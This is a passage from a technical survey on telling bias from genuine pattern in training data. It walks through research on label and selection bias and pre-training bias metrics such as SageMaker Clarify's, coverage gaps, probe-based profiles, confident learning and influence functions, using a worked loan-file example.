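All four views rely on something outside the dataset to distinguish bias from pattern: evidence of harm, reference data, a judgement about which causes are legitimate, or knowledge of how people will use the model. These are hard to obtain and often disputed, so it would be useful if analysing the data alone could replace them. Researchers have shown mathematically that a dataset can rule out some explanations of a gap between groups, given assumptions about how bias works. Usually several explanations remain, and nothing in the dataset favours one over another.

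### Assumptions about what nobody can observe

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) divides a decision into three spaces. The construct space contains qualities that cannot be observed directly, such as a college applicant's "grit", or perseverance towards a goal. The observed space contains measurements of those qualities, such as a survey score, and the decision space contains the outcomes, here admission or rejection. Nobody can directly check how far the measurements distort the qualities they are meant to capture.

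A distortion counts as structural bias if it changes the distances between groups more than the distances within them. A test that takes 50 points off every score in one group is structurally biased, because it moves that group relative to the others without changing the distances within it. Taking 50 points off everybody's score would not be structural bias, because it changes no distances.

Any claim about the construct space must start from an assumption, and Friedler and colleagues describe two. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements closely match the qualities. "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of those qualities, so any large difference in the data comes from measurement. They also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but decision-makers should ignore the differences because these come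 from circumstances such as the quality of local schools. Both readings use the same mathematics, but no data could refute the moral one.

A fairness method that suits one assumption fails under the other. If test scores accurately reflect applicants' ability, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores similarly, and forcing equal admission rates across groups would be unfair to individuals. If the groups are equal in ability and the test is structurally biased, equal admission rates avoid discrimination, while treating similar scores similarly carries the test's bias into admissions decisions.

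Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, turn the two assumptions into exact statements. If Y′ is the true quality, Y the recorded label and Z the group, then "what you see is what you get" means Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of Z. For a yes-or-no quality, the latter is the equal-rates assumption: without bias, every group would have the same rate of good outcomes. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either statement is ever quite true, so they add a scale between them:

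real gap = α × recorded gap

In the loan file, the recorded gap is 20 percentage points, and α is the share of that gap that is real. If α is 1, all 20 points are real, and if α is 0.5, only 10 are. The value matters because a model that approves both groups equally often despite a real gap of 10 points can be right about at most 95% of people, averaged over the two groups. α can't be calculated from the file, so somebody has to supply it.

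Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that many disputes over fairness measures are really about such assumptions. In his lending example, women have worse repayment records than men. If this is because clerks gave men more leeway over late payments, the bank has reason to correct for the difference, but if it came from choices people are responsible for, the bank could leave the records alone. Binns adds that the group that looks weaker in the data might even be the better qualified one. The repayment records could look the same in all of these cases.

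### Different worlds with identical data

A dataset, however large, can at best reveal the joint distribution of its columns, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, point out that most fairness criteria depend only on this distribution and so can't settle questions of fairness. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) illustrates this with an admissions case like Berkeley's. Without a column for department, nobody can tell from the data whether the committee favoured one gender or men and women applied to different departments.

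Adding that column would help, but some differences stay hidden no matter what anyone records. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) constructs two causal models that have the same causal diagram and produce the same data but differ greatly in counterfactual fairness.

Suppose a lender approves half of the men and half of the women who apply. It may be that sex never affects a decision, or that every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been of the other sex. The approval rates are the same in both cases, and the data can't distinguish them because nobody sees both decisions for the same person. The earlier calculation of what a woman would have earned as a man avoided this problem only by assuming exact equations for salary and balance, which a causal diagram doesn't provide.

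### When label bias leaves a trace

Bias leaves traces in a dataset if it acts in a simple enough way. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that nobody can observe and a process that distorts its data, then ask which datasets could result. They consider two versions of the fair world, one that satisfies the equal-rates assumption and one that satisfies the equal-treatment assumption. Equal treatment means that, without bias, people with the same relevant features would have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. They call this assumption "We're All Equal", but Friedler and colleagues use that phrase for something much closer to equal rates.

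In their model of label bias, the chance that somebody changes a fair label depends only on that label and the person's group. Let t be the share of people who deserve a favourable label, r the chance that a deserving person gets one, and s the chance that an undeserving person gets one anyway. Then

recorded rate = r × t + s × (1 − t)

This holds, with the same r and s, for a group as a whole and for its members with any particular features. If we also assume that the deserving are more likely to get a favourable label than the undeserving, every recorded rate must lie between s and r. So r is at least the group's highest recorded rate, and s is at most its lowest.

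Favier and colleagues apply this to two invented datasets, called A and B here. The table gives the number of people with a favourable label:

| | Men in A | Women in A | Men in B | Women in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

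In dataset A, the men's recorded rates run from 0 to 1, so s must be 0 and r must be 1. All the men's labels are therefore correct, and their fair rate is 45/63 = 5/7, or 71%. The women's lowest rate is also 0, so s is again 0, but their highest is 2/3, so r can be anything from 2/3 to 1. Their fair rate, (10/37)/r, therefore lies between 10/37 (27%) and 15/37 (41%). No single rate fits both sexes, so under the equal-rates assumption, label bias of this kind can't have produced dataset A.

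In general, the fair rate for a group must lie between these limits:

lower limit = 1 − (group's unfavourable share / highest unfavourable share for any features)

upper limit = group's favourable share / highest favourable share for any features

In dataset B, the limits are 1/3 and 5/6 for men, and 1/6 and 2/3 for women. Any fair rate from 1/3 to 2/3 fits both, so label bias could explain this dataset.

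Even then, the data doesn't reveal what the bias was. If the fair rate was 2/3, the labelers could have been too harsh, rejecting a third of the deserving women and a sixth of the deserving men. If it was 1/3, they could have been too generous, accepting everyone who deserved it, along with a third of the undeserving men and a sixth of the undeserving women. Both cases produce exactly the rates in the table.

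Under the equal-treatment assumption, the conclusions about the two datasets are reversed. In dataset A, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's rate for every degree: 0 against 0, 1/2 against 3/4, and 2/3 against 1. Label bias easily explains this, for instance if someone rejected a third of the deserving women.

Dataset B no longer fits, because men with a master's degree and men with a doctorate have the same recorded rate, so they must also have the same fair rate. Under equal treatment, women with those two degrees also share one fair rate, so their recorded rates should match, but they are 1/3 and 2/3. More generally, if each degree is plotted with the men's recorded rate on one axis and the women's on the other, label bias under equal treatment requires the points to lie on a straight line. Two points always lie on a line, so the test needs at least three sets of features.

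Someone who believes in equal rates will therefore conclude that only dataset B can result from label bias, while someone who believes in equal treatment will conclude that only dataset A can, even if they agree on every number and every step of the mathematics.

These verdicts are also less certain than they appear. All 21 men with doctorates in dataset A have a favourable label, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 87%. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions require exact knowledge of the recorded rates, and that some are unrealistically strict for real data.

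A more serious limit is that the test assumes bias within a group depends only on the fair label. Suppose prejudiced managers reject many good female candidates but never dare to reject one with an outstanding record. The outstanding women would have a recorded rate of 1, which forces r to be 1 for all women. The test would then treat every deserving woman as if she had received a favourable label, and could wrongly rule out label bias.

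*"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (Favier and Calders, 2024) shows that many fairness methods rely on a similar assumption, that bias never changes how members of the same group rank against each other. The paper gives the example of a hiring model that favours men, which may rank a man who writes his CV in the third person above one who writes "I", because every "he" makes his sex easier to detect.

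Dropping the assumption altogether doesn't fix the test. Favier and Calders prove that if bias may treat every individual differently, then for any fair world and any dataset, some biasing process leads from one to the other. The proof is almost trivial, but the result means that no dataset can rule out unrestricted bias.

### Missing people can explain any gap

Selection bias is harder to rule out than label bias. Favier and colleagues assume that a person's chance of appearing in the dataset depends only on their group and label. The result is simplest in terms of odds, the number of favourable labels divided by the number of unfavourable ones:

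recorded odds = δ × true odds

Here δ is the share of favourable cases that reach the dataset divided by the share of unfavourable cases that do. Whatever the recorded odds, we can choose a δ for each group that makes the groups' true odds equal. Any dataset could therefore have come from groups with equal true rates through biased selection, and no analysis of the data alone can rule this out.

In the loan file, the odds of success are 360/240 = 1.5 for men and 120/180 = 0.67 for women. The true rates could still be equal if the men's records are complete and δ for women is 4/9, as in the history with the forgotten branch system, where the file contains 120 of the 270 successful women and all 180 of the others. Explaining dataset A in the same way would require about 85% of the women with favourable labels to be missing. That seems far-fetched only because of what people know about how organisations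 keep records.

The equal-treatment assumption is easier to test. With selection bias, the women's odds divided by the men's odds must be the same for every degree. In dataset A, the ratio is 1/3 for master's degrees but zero for doctorates, because no man with a doctorate has an unfavourable label. In dataset B, it is 1 for bachelor's degrees and 1/4 for master's degrees. Taking the rates in the table as exact, the verdicts are:

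| Assumed fair world | Kind of bias | Could it produce A? | Could it produce B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Label bias | No | Yes |
| Equal rates | Selection bias | Yes | Yes |
| Equal treatment | Label bias | Yes | No |
| Equal treatment | Selection bias | No | No |

Selection bias can also make a correct model look unfair. Suppose, combining the examples of the forgotten branch and the two loan products, that 300 of the 450 women wanted the car loan and 150 the business loan. The lender approved 80% of the women who wanted the car loan and 20% of those who wanted the business loan, the same rates as for men, and the true overall rate is 60% for both sexes. If the file is missing five in nine of the women who were approved, it over-represents women who wanted the business loan, because most of them were refused and so stayed in the file. A model with the right probabilities would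 then predict an average of 60% for the men in the file but only about 53% for the women. A developer who forced that gap to zero would overcorrect, because the model's probabilities were already right.

Favier and colleagues use this effect to explain earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which models trained to equalise outcomes handled label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. One model avoided the problem by measuring the gap on a separate, unbiased sample, which didn't need labels. So a reference sample would help even if it recorded only who applied.

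A lender's data is incomplete in another way, because it records repayment only for people who got a loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such data can still reveal about the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. In simple cases, the answer is a range. Suppose everyone who got a loan from the invented lender repaid it. Then between 40% and 100% of female applicants would have repaid, depending on the 180 who were refused, and between 60% and 100% of male applicants. The rates could be equal, or there could be a large gap in either direction. Lending to 60 of the refused women as an experiment narrowed the women's range to between 53% and 67%, which analyzing the original file could not have done.

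### Adding assumptions until there is one answer

Researchers can get a single answer by making enough assumptions. Zhang and colleagues try to recover the decision each person deserved, which they call the "desert decision". *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) also treats recorded labels as distorted versions of hidden ones, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that its assumptions always lead to a unique answer.

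The method takes people who are otherwise alike and divides them into four cells, by whether they belong to the advantaged or disadvantaged group and by whether an auxiliary variable is "low" or "high". Each cell has three unknowns: the share of people who deserve a favourable decision, the share of the deserving who don't get one, and the share of the undeserving who do. The data supplies only four numbers, the rate of favourable decisions in each cell, so infinitely many combinations of the twelve unknowns fit it.

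Three assumptions reduce the unknowns to four:

| Assumption | Unknowns that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Deserved decisions are fair: among people who are otherwise alike, the deserved rate is the same in both groups | 10 |
| Unfairness runs in one direction: nobody favours the undeserving in the disadvantaged group or rejects the deserving in the advantaged group | 6 |
| The auxiliary variable helps predict what people deserve but doesn't affect the unfairness | 4 |

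The fairness assumption is equal treatment again, now applied to the deserved decision. The four remaining unknowns are the deserved rates for low and high values of the auxiliary variable, the share α of deserving disadvantaged people whom decision-makers reject, and the share β of undeserving advantaged people whom they accept. (This α has nothing to do with the scale in Yeom and Tschantz's work.)

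In an invented example, 20% of people with a low value and 50% of those with a high value deserve a favourable decision. Decision-makers reject 40% of deserving disadvantaged applicants and accept 10% of undeserving advantaged ones. The recorded rates are then:

disadvantaged, low: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

disadvantaged, high: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

advantaged, low: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

advantaged, high: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

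An analyst who sees only these four results can work backwards. In the disadvantaged group, unfairness multiplies both acceptance rates by the same 0.6, so it drops out of their ratio. The deserved rate for high values must therefore be 0.30/0.12 = 2.5 times the rate for low values. In the advantaged group, unfairness multiplies both rejection rates by the same 0.9, so the undeserving share for low values must be 0.72/0.45 = 1.6 times the share for high values. Only one pair of deserved rates satisfies both conditions. The formula that Zhang and colleagues derive gives it directly:

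deserved rate = disadvantaged group's rate × (0.55 − 0.28) / (0.30 × (1 − 0.28) − 0.12 × (1 − 0.55))

The fraction is 0.27/0.162 = 5/3, which turns 0.12 into 0.2 and 0.30 into 0.5, the correct answers.

Data can also show that the assumptions are false. If the assumptions hold, the advantaged group's recorded rate must be at least as high as the disadvantaged group's for each value of the auxiliary variable. The recorded rate must also vary with the auxiliary variable in both groups, and in the same direction. If any of these conditions fails, at least one assumption is false, though it isn't always possible to tell which.

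Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. The example passes them all, but so would a world without unfairness, in which 12% and 30% of the disadvantaged group and 28% and 55% of the advantaged group deserved a favourable decision, because the recorded rates would be identical. The two worlds differ only in whether the groups deserve the same rates, which is the assumption that made the calculation possible. Zhang and colleagues accept that passing the checks doesn't establish their assumptions, and that people have to judge those assumptions case by case from knowledge of the subject.

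### An estimate from the résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 4,870 résumés with randomly assigned names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Their auxiliary variable was the quality, high or low, that the experimenters had given each résumé. They estimate that 1.6% of employers' decisions differed from what the applicant deserved (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%). Most of the unfairness was rejection of deserving applicants with Black-sounding names, and little was favouritism towards undeserving applicants with white-sounding names. The estimated chance that an employer would reject a deserving Black applicant was near zero for most résumés, but about 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200, almost all of them for jobs as sales representatives.

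The total of 1.6% is expected given the callback gap. Half of the résumés had Black-sounding names, and their callback rate was 3.2 percentage points lower, so if the whole gap is unfairness in one direction, it affects about 1.6% of all decisions. This total depends mainly on the experiment's random assignment. The split between discrimination and favouritism is new and depends on the auxiliary variable.

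Zhang and colleagues defend their choice of variable by pointing out that employers never saw the quality grade, so it shouldn't have affected how prejudiced they were. But if employers never saw the grade, it could predict callbacks only by reflecting something they did see on the résumé that the other columns don't capture. If an impressive honour or skill also made employers less prejudiced, the assumption would fail, so the split is less certain than the total.

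### How far wrong assumptions shift the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers deliberately break such assumptions and recalculate. Suppose the decision-makers in the invented example also accept 2% of undeserving disadvantaged applicants, which breaks the assumption that unfairness runs in one direction. The recorded rates for that group rise to 0.136 and 0.31, and the formula gives deserved rates of 0.227 and 0.517 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. The error is small and roughly proportional to the violation.

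Zhang and colleagues find that their résumé estimates change little when their assumptions are mildly or moderately violated, but can change substantially when the violations are severe. In their simulations with 4,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the amount of unfairness contained the true value 96% of the time when the assumptions held. This fell to 84% when, in each group, 10% of decisions about people covered by the one-direction rule broke it. The interval accounts for chance but not for false assumptions, so it can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

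Other conclusions are more fragile. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied tools that predict reoffending but learn from arrests, and found on two real datasets that even small biases in the labels can cast doubt on whether a tool is fair. Suppose, for example, that 40% of people with a certain score are rearrested in each of two groups, so the score seems to mean the same for both. If there are no false arrests, and the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 90% in the other, the true reoffending rates are 50% and about 44%.

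*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) repeated the analysis by Fogliato and colleagues under varying assumptions. It warns that sensitivity analysis can create a false sense of security if the assumptions are unrealistic. If an analyst assumes that arrest rates differ between groups by at most 1%, almost any conclusion will hold. The analyst needs outside evidence, such as a survey of offending, to know how large a difference to allow.

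*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that researchers should prefer explicit, falsifiable assumptions to methods that fail silently. For the loan file, the lender could state that it has every application on record, that prejudice affected only women who would have repaid, and that this prejudice was equally strong at every branch. An auditor could check the first statement against the branches' systems and test the other two by lending to some refused applicants of each sex at each branch.

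## Checking tables and labels before a model is trained

Such assumptions are easier to state after measuring the file. A pre-training check measures the data before anyone trains the intended model. The simplest checks only count rows. Others train a probe model, a small model used only to examine the data and never to make decisions, or compare some of the labels with better ones. The loan file is useful for testing all of these checks because it has three known histories: men and women wanted different products, officers were prejudiced, or a branch's records went missing. A check that could tell bias from pattern would have to give different results for the three.

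### Counting people and outcomes

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, built a standard set of bias measures into SageMaker Clarify. The tool's documentation, *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, lists eight measures that don't require a model. Amazon closed the tool to new customers in July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, but anyone can calculate the measures in a spreadsheet.

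Class imbalance compares the sizes of two groups:

class imbalance = (men − women) / (men + women) = (600 − 300)/900 = 0.33

Class imbalance runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two groups are the same size. According to AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)*, a model may fit the larger group at the expense of the smaller one. But 0.33 indicates a faulty sample only if women make up more than a third of the target population, which can't be determined from the file. Recovering the 150 lost records would lower the figure to 0.14, but 0.33 alone doesn't indicate that records are missing.

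The difference in proportions of labels is the group gap under another name: 360/600 − 120/300 = 0.20. Total variation distance extends it to more than two outcomes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of each outcome:

½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.20

With only two outcomes, the total variation distance equals the size of the difference in proportions. Suppose the lender also offers smaller loans than people asked for. Of the men, 50% get the full amount, 10% get less and 40% get nothing, while for women the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. If smaller loans count as approvals, both groups have a 60% approval rate, so the difference in proportions is zero, but the total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.30. AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* interprets the measure as the share of one group's outcomes that would have to change to match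 the other's, which is 30% here.

Demographic disparity starts from the outcomes and asks who is in each pile. Women received 180 of the 420 refusals and 120 of the 480 approvals, so the disparity is 180/420 − 120/480 = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* describes a version that repeats this calculation within subgroups and averages the results, weighting each subgroup by its size. In the two-product history, the subgroups are the products:

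| | Men approved | Women approved | Women's share of refusals | Women's share of approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 0 |
| Business loan | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 160 of 320 | 40 of 80 | 0 |

The conditional disparity is (500 × 0 + 400 × 0)/900 = 0. For Berkeley's six largest departments, the same method gives a disparity of 0.14 overall and about −0.02 within departments.

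A zero here means that the recorded approval rates don't differ by sex among people who wanted the same product. This distinguishes the two-product history from one in which officers treated women worse than men who asked for the same loan. It doesn't show that product is fair to hold constant, that the approved applicants deserved their loans or that the file is complete. If product played no part in the decisions, the measure would stay at 0.18 whether the cause was prejudiced officers or a forgotten branch system, so we couldn't use it to tell which had happened.

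Opposite disparities can also cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply at each of two branches. One branch approves 60 men and 40 women, and the other approves 40 men and 60 women. The disparities are 0.2 and −0.2, so the conditional disparity is zero even though approval rates differ by sex at both branches. Anyone using this measure should also look at the subgroup figures.

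All these measures need a column for the protected attribute, and conditional disparity also needs a column that defines the subgroups. Every measure except class imbalance also needs labels, and the formulas assume the labels are correct. AWS's *Pre-training Data Bias* defines bias as an imbalance across groups in the data or in a model's behaviour. By that definition the loan file is biased in all three histories, so "bias metric" in a Clarify report is best read as the size of a gap between groups.

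### Missing combinations

The loan file has plenty of women but might have almost no widowed women over 60. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) search for such gaps in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They call any combination of values a pattern, and the number of rows that match it its coverage. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a threshold. For the threshold, they cite a rule of thumb of about 30 rows and a recommendation of 20 to 50 for minor subgroups in surveys.

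If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it also has too few widowed Hispanic women, so the search doesn't need to list both. It reports only maximal uncovered patterns, which have too few rows but would have enough if any one condition were dropped. Even so, the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of columns, and Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always list them all in a reasonable time. Gaps involving only one or two columns are usually the most important and much quicker to find. Searching a million Airbnb listings with 35 columns for these gaps took about 10 seconds.

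They also examined 6,889 people in the COMPAS data, using sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of only 10 rows, each value on its own had enough data, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined just two values. Only two people in the data were widowed and Hispanic, and both had offended repeatedly. A model could generalize from those two or, more likely, rely on patterns learned from everyone else. Either could produce a wrong prediction for another widowed Hispanic defendant.

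To see whether gaps matter, Asudeh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict reoffending with between 0 and 80 Hispanic women in the training data, and tested it on 20 others. Its accuracy on those 20 was below 50% when the training data included no Hispanic women, and rose as more were added. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so a test on the whole population would have missed the problem. The improvement slowed at around 40 women, which the researchers take as support for the rule of thumb. But each of the 20 test cases changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, so it is very uncertain where the improvement slowed. The need for more data also varies between groups, and Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a group from the training data usually had little effect on a model's fairness.

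A coverage test needs the columns of interest and someone who knows the subject well enough to rule out patterns that are empty because they are practically impossible, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. For the COMPAS data, researchers excluded unknown marital status and married or divorced teenagers, then used a program to work out what data to collect. One suggestion was to collect records of widowed people over 60 from the smaller racial groups, because each record helps fill several gaps at once.

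Asudeh and colleagues leave the label out of their patterns, but including it could help with the loan file. If the 150 missing women were all the women that one branch approved, a search over sex, branch and outcome would find that the branch had refused women but no approved ones. The cause could be lost records or extreme prejudice, but the lender would know which branch to investigate.

### The Data Bias Profile

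Counts are of little use for checking whether the labels are right. Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile combines a count, the representation difference (the same as class imbalance), with two measures based on probe models.

Training a probe to predict the protected attribute from the other features measures how well those features act as proxies for it. The probe is judged by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the two-product loan file, predicting sex from product alone gives an AUC of 0.67. Ceccon and colleagues found 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.93 for sex in Adult, where the family relationship column includes "husband" and "wife". For sex in a collection of chest X-rays, the AUC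 was 0.998.

The measure for label bias, separation difference, uses a second probe that predicts the recorded label. Prejudiced officers leave some strong female applicants among the refused, so the probe should find it harder to rank approved women above refused ones. The measure averages two comparisons:

separation difference = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

A is the chance that the probe ranks an approved man above a refused man, and B is the chance that it ranks an approved woman above a refused woman. C is the chance that it ranks an approved man above a refused woman, and D is the chance that it ranks an approved woman above a refused man.

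For the loan file, the probe's features never include the protected attribute. In the two-product history, the only feature is the product. In the officer history, suppose the features predict perfectly who would repay, and predict sex either perfectly or not at all.

| History | A | B | C | D | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two products, no prejudice | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
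| Prejudiced officers, features hide sex | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Prejudiced officers, features reveal sex | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The measure is highest where every label is correct, and it fails to detect the prejudice at all when the features do not reveal sex. Rearranging the formula as ½ × [(A − D) + (C − B)] shows why. Each bracket compares how well approved men and approved women score against the same refused people. The result is positive whenever the probe scores approved men higher than approved women, whether because it has learned prejudice or because more of the men wanted car loans.

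Ceccon and colleagues tested their measures by adding bias to seven datasets. They removed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group, changed up to 95% of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or added a new feature that was increasingly correlated with the protected attribute. Each measure mostly rose with the kind of bias it was designed to detect and stayed roughly level when the other kinds were added. The one exception was the label measure on the COMPAS data, which barely moved as more labels were changed. Weak proxies for race may be part of the reason, given what happens in the loan file when sex is hard to infer from the features. They can't be the whole reason, because the measure did rise on Folktables, a dataset from an American census survey, where the proxies are equally weak (0.68).

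This test shows that the measures respond when bias increases in a dataset that otherwise stays the same. It doesn't show what a given value means in an unaltered dataset, and a developer normally has only one such value. Ceccon and colleagues offer no thresholds between mild and excessive bias, and recommend using the profile to compare datasets. They also concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from "uncorrupted" data that naturally contains group differences. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* uses the term "no fair lunch" for the general problem that opposite causal explanations can fit the same data.

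The profile needs the protected attribute and probe models, but no trusted labels. Its proxy measure is the easiest to interpret, because how well the features predict sex can be measured from the dataset without knowing any unobserved true values.

### Why proxies matter for wrong labels

The *Primer* also reports an experiment on how wrong labels interact with proxies. The experiment covered 11 combinations of medical image dataset and attribute, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each, a random 25% of the sick people in one group were marked as healthy. Ten models were trained on the damaged labels and ten on the original ones, and all of them were tested on undamaged data.

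Mislabelling one group caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when a probe predicted group membership from the images with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group's results got worse as the group became easier to predict, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Sex was hard to predict from photographs of the retina (AUC 0.64) and easy to predict from chest X-rays (AUC 0.98 or more).

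An identity from probability theory explains this. A model's prediction for an image x is a mixture of what is true of each group a:

p(label | x) = sum over groups of p(label | x, a) × p(a | x)

If the features x contain little information about group, the model gives everyone the same average of the groups' approval rates, so correct labels in one group partly offset wrong labels in the other. In the officer history, 360 men and 180 women would repay, and all of these men but only 120 of the women got loans. A model whose features don't indicate sex gives all 540 people a score of 480/540 = 0.89. If the features do indicate sex, the men get 1.00 and the women 0.67.

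### Looking for suspicious labels

The same mechanism affects confident learning, a popular way of finding wrong labels. A developer splits the data into parts, trains a probe on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out, repeating this until every row has a prediction. For each label, the developer then averages the probability that the probe gave it in the rows that carry it. A row is suspicious if the probe's most likely label differs from the one the row carries and has a probability at least as high as the average for that predicted label.

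In the officer history, this method flags exactly the 60 women whom officers wrongly refused, provided the features hide sex. Creditworthy applicants then score 0.89, which is also the average for approved applicants. If the features reveal sex, the probe learns the officers' prejudice and scores creditworthy women at 0.67. The average for approved applicants is 0.92, so the method finds none of the 60.

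The method can also raise false alarms. In the two-product history, it flags everyone who was refused a car loan or granted a business loan, which is 120 men and 60 women, or 20% of each group. All these labels are correct, but they look suspicious because the probe lacks the other information the officers had.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted confident learning to images in which the label is an outline around an object. Using 30,000 pictures of faces, they shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from zero to 25% and then 50%, the suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly identified that the women's outlines were too small. When the researchers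 shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the method had no correct outlines of women to learn from.

This experiment also shows the danger of judging a model by damaged labels. When the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points measured against the original outlines, but fell from 11.4 to 10.0 measured against the damaged ones. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect".

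The suspected error rate in photographs of skin lesions was 13.9% for people with lighter skin and 27.2% for people with darker skin before the researchers changed anything. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or lesions there may be harder to outline. The researchers say that disagreement between probe and label can also come from the probe's own errors, so they treat the result as a signal of possible label bias. Confident learning needs a probe and, to compare groups, the protected attribute. It doesn't need trusted labels, though a few would help confirm what it finds.

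### Tracing mistakes back to training examples

Influence functions start from a model's mistakes and estimate which training examples caused them. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this directly but would take far too long, so the method uses calculus. Each example has a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. The influence of training example j on test case k is the rate at which the loss on k changes as j gets more weight:

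influence of j on k ≈ −(gradient of loss on k) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on j)

A gradient shows how a loss changes as the model's parameters change. The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the average loss, which determines how far the parameters move when an example gets more weight. A positive influence means the training example makes the prediction for the test case worse.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its score for creditworthy women. The training data has three such women, labelled 1, 1 and 0, and the 0 is an officer's wrongful refusal. If the loss is half the squared error, the best score is the average label, 2/3, each gradient is the score minus the label, and H is 1. For a test case correctly labelled 1, the gradient is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The influence of the wrongful refusal is then −(−1/3) × (2/3) = 0.22, and the influence of each correct label is −(−1/3) × (−1/3) = −0.11.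 Only the wrongful refusal has a positive influence, which correctly identifies it as the wrong label.

If the same officer also refused the woman in the test case, her label is 0 and the signs reverse. The wrongful refusal gets −0.44 and appears helpful, while the correct labels get 0.22 and appear harmful. Influence functions therefore need trusted labels for the test cases and a trained model.

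Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested the method on about 12,000 handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard set of digits. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, trained a small neural network and averaged each training example's influence over all the test images the network got wrong. With a suitable cut-off, they flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070) and only 0.40% of the correct ones (roughly 40), so someone rechecking the flagged images would spend little time on correct labels.

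The method did much less well on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabeled 20% of the X-rays showing fluid around the lungs as clear. Wrong labels again tended to have higher influence, but their scores overlapped far more with those of correct labels. For one X-ray that the model misclassified, three of the ten most harmful training examples had wrong labels. If about half of the X-rays showed fluid, around one label in ten was wrong, and a random ten would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. The method may have done worse partly because the model had 11 million parameters, so the researchers calculated the Hessian only for its last layer.

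In both tests, the errors were in one class of image, which stood in for a disadvantaged group of people. To find label bias, a developer would also need data on the protected attribute, and would have to check whether the flagged errors were more common in one group.

### Correcting labels by assumption

In 2019, Jiang and Nachum proposed a way to correct for biased labels without identifying which labels are biased. They assumed that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition chosen by the developer, such as equal rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. Under these assumptions, training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels. A program finds the weights by training a model, measuring how far it departs from the condition, adjusting the weights and training again. The method doesn't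 change the recorded labels, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might see altered labels as falsified data.

For the loan table, with equal rates as the condition and sex as the only feature, the formula gives an approved woman 1.72 times the weight of a refused woman, and an approved man 0.76 times the weight of a refused man. Both groups end up with an approval rate of 53%, whichever history produced the table. In the histories with prejudiced officers or lost records, the true rate was 60% for both sexes, so the correction closes the gap but also lowers the men's rate, which was already correct. In the two-product history, it removes a gap that came from what people had applied for. The method needs the protected attribute and repeated training, and in place of trusted labels it relies on a disputed assumption, here that the true rates are equal.

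### Comparing labellers with an expert

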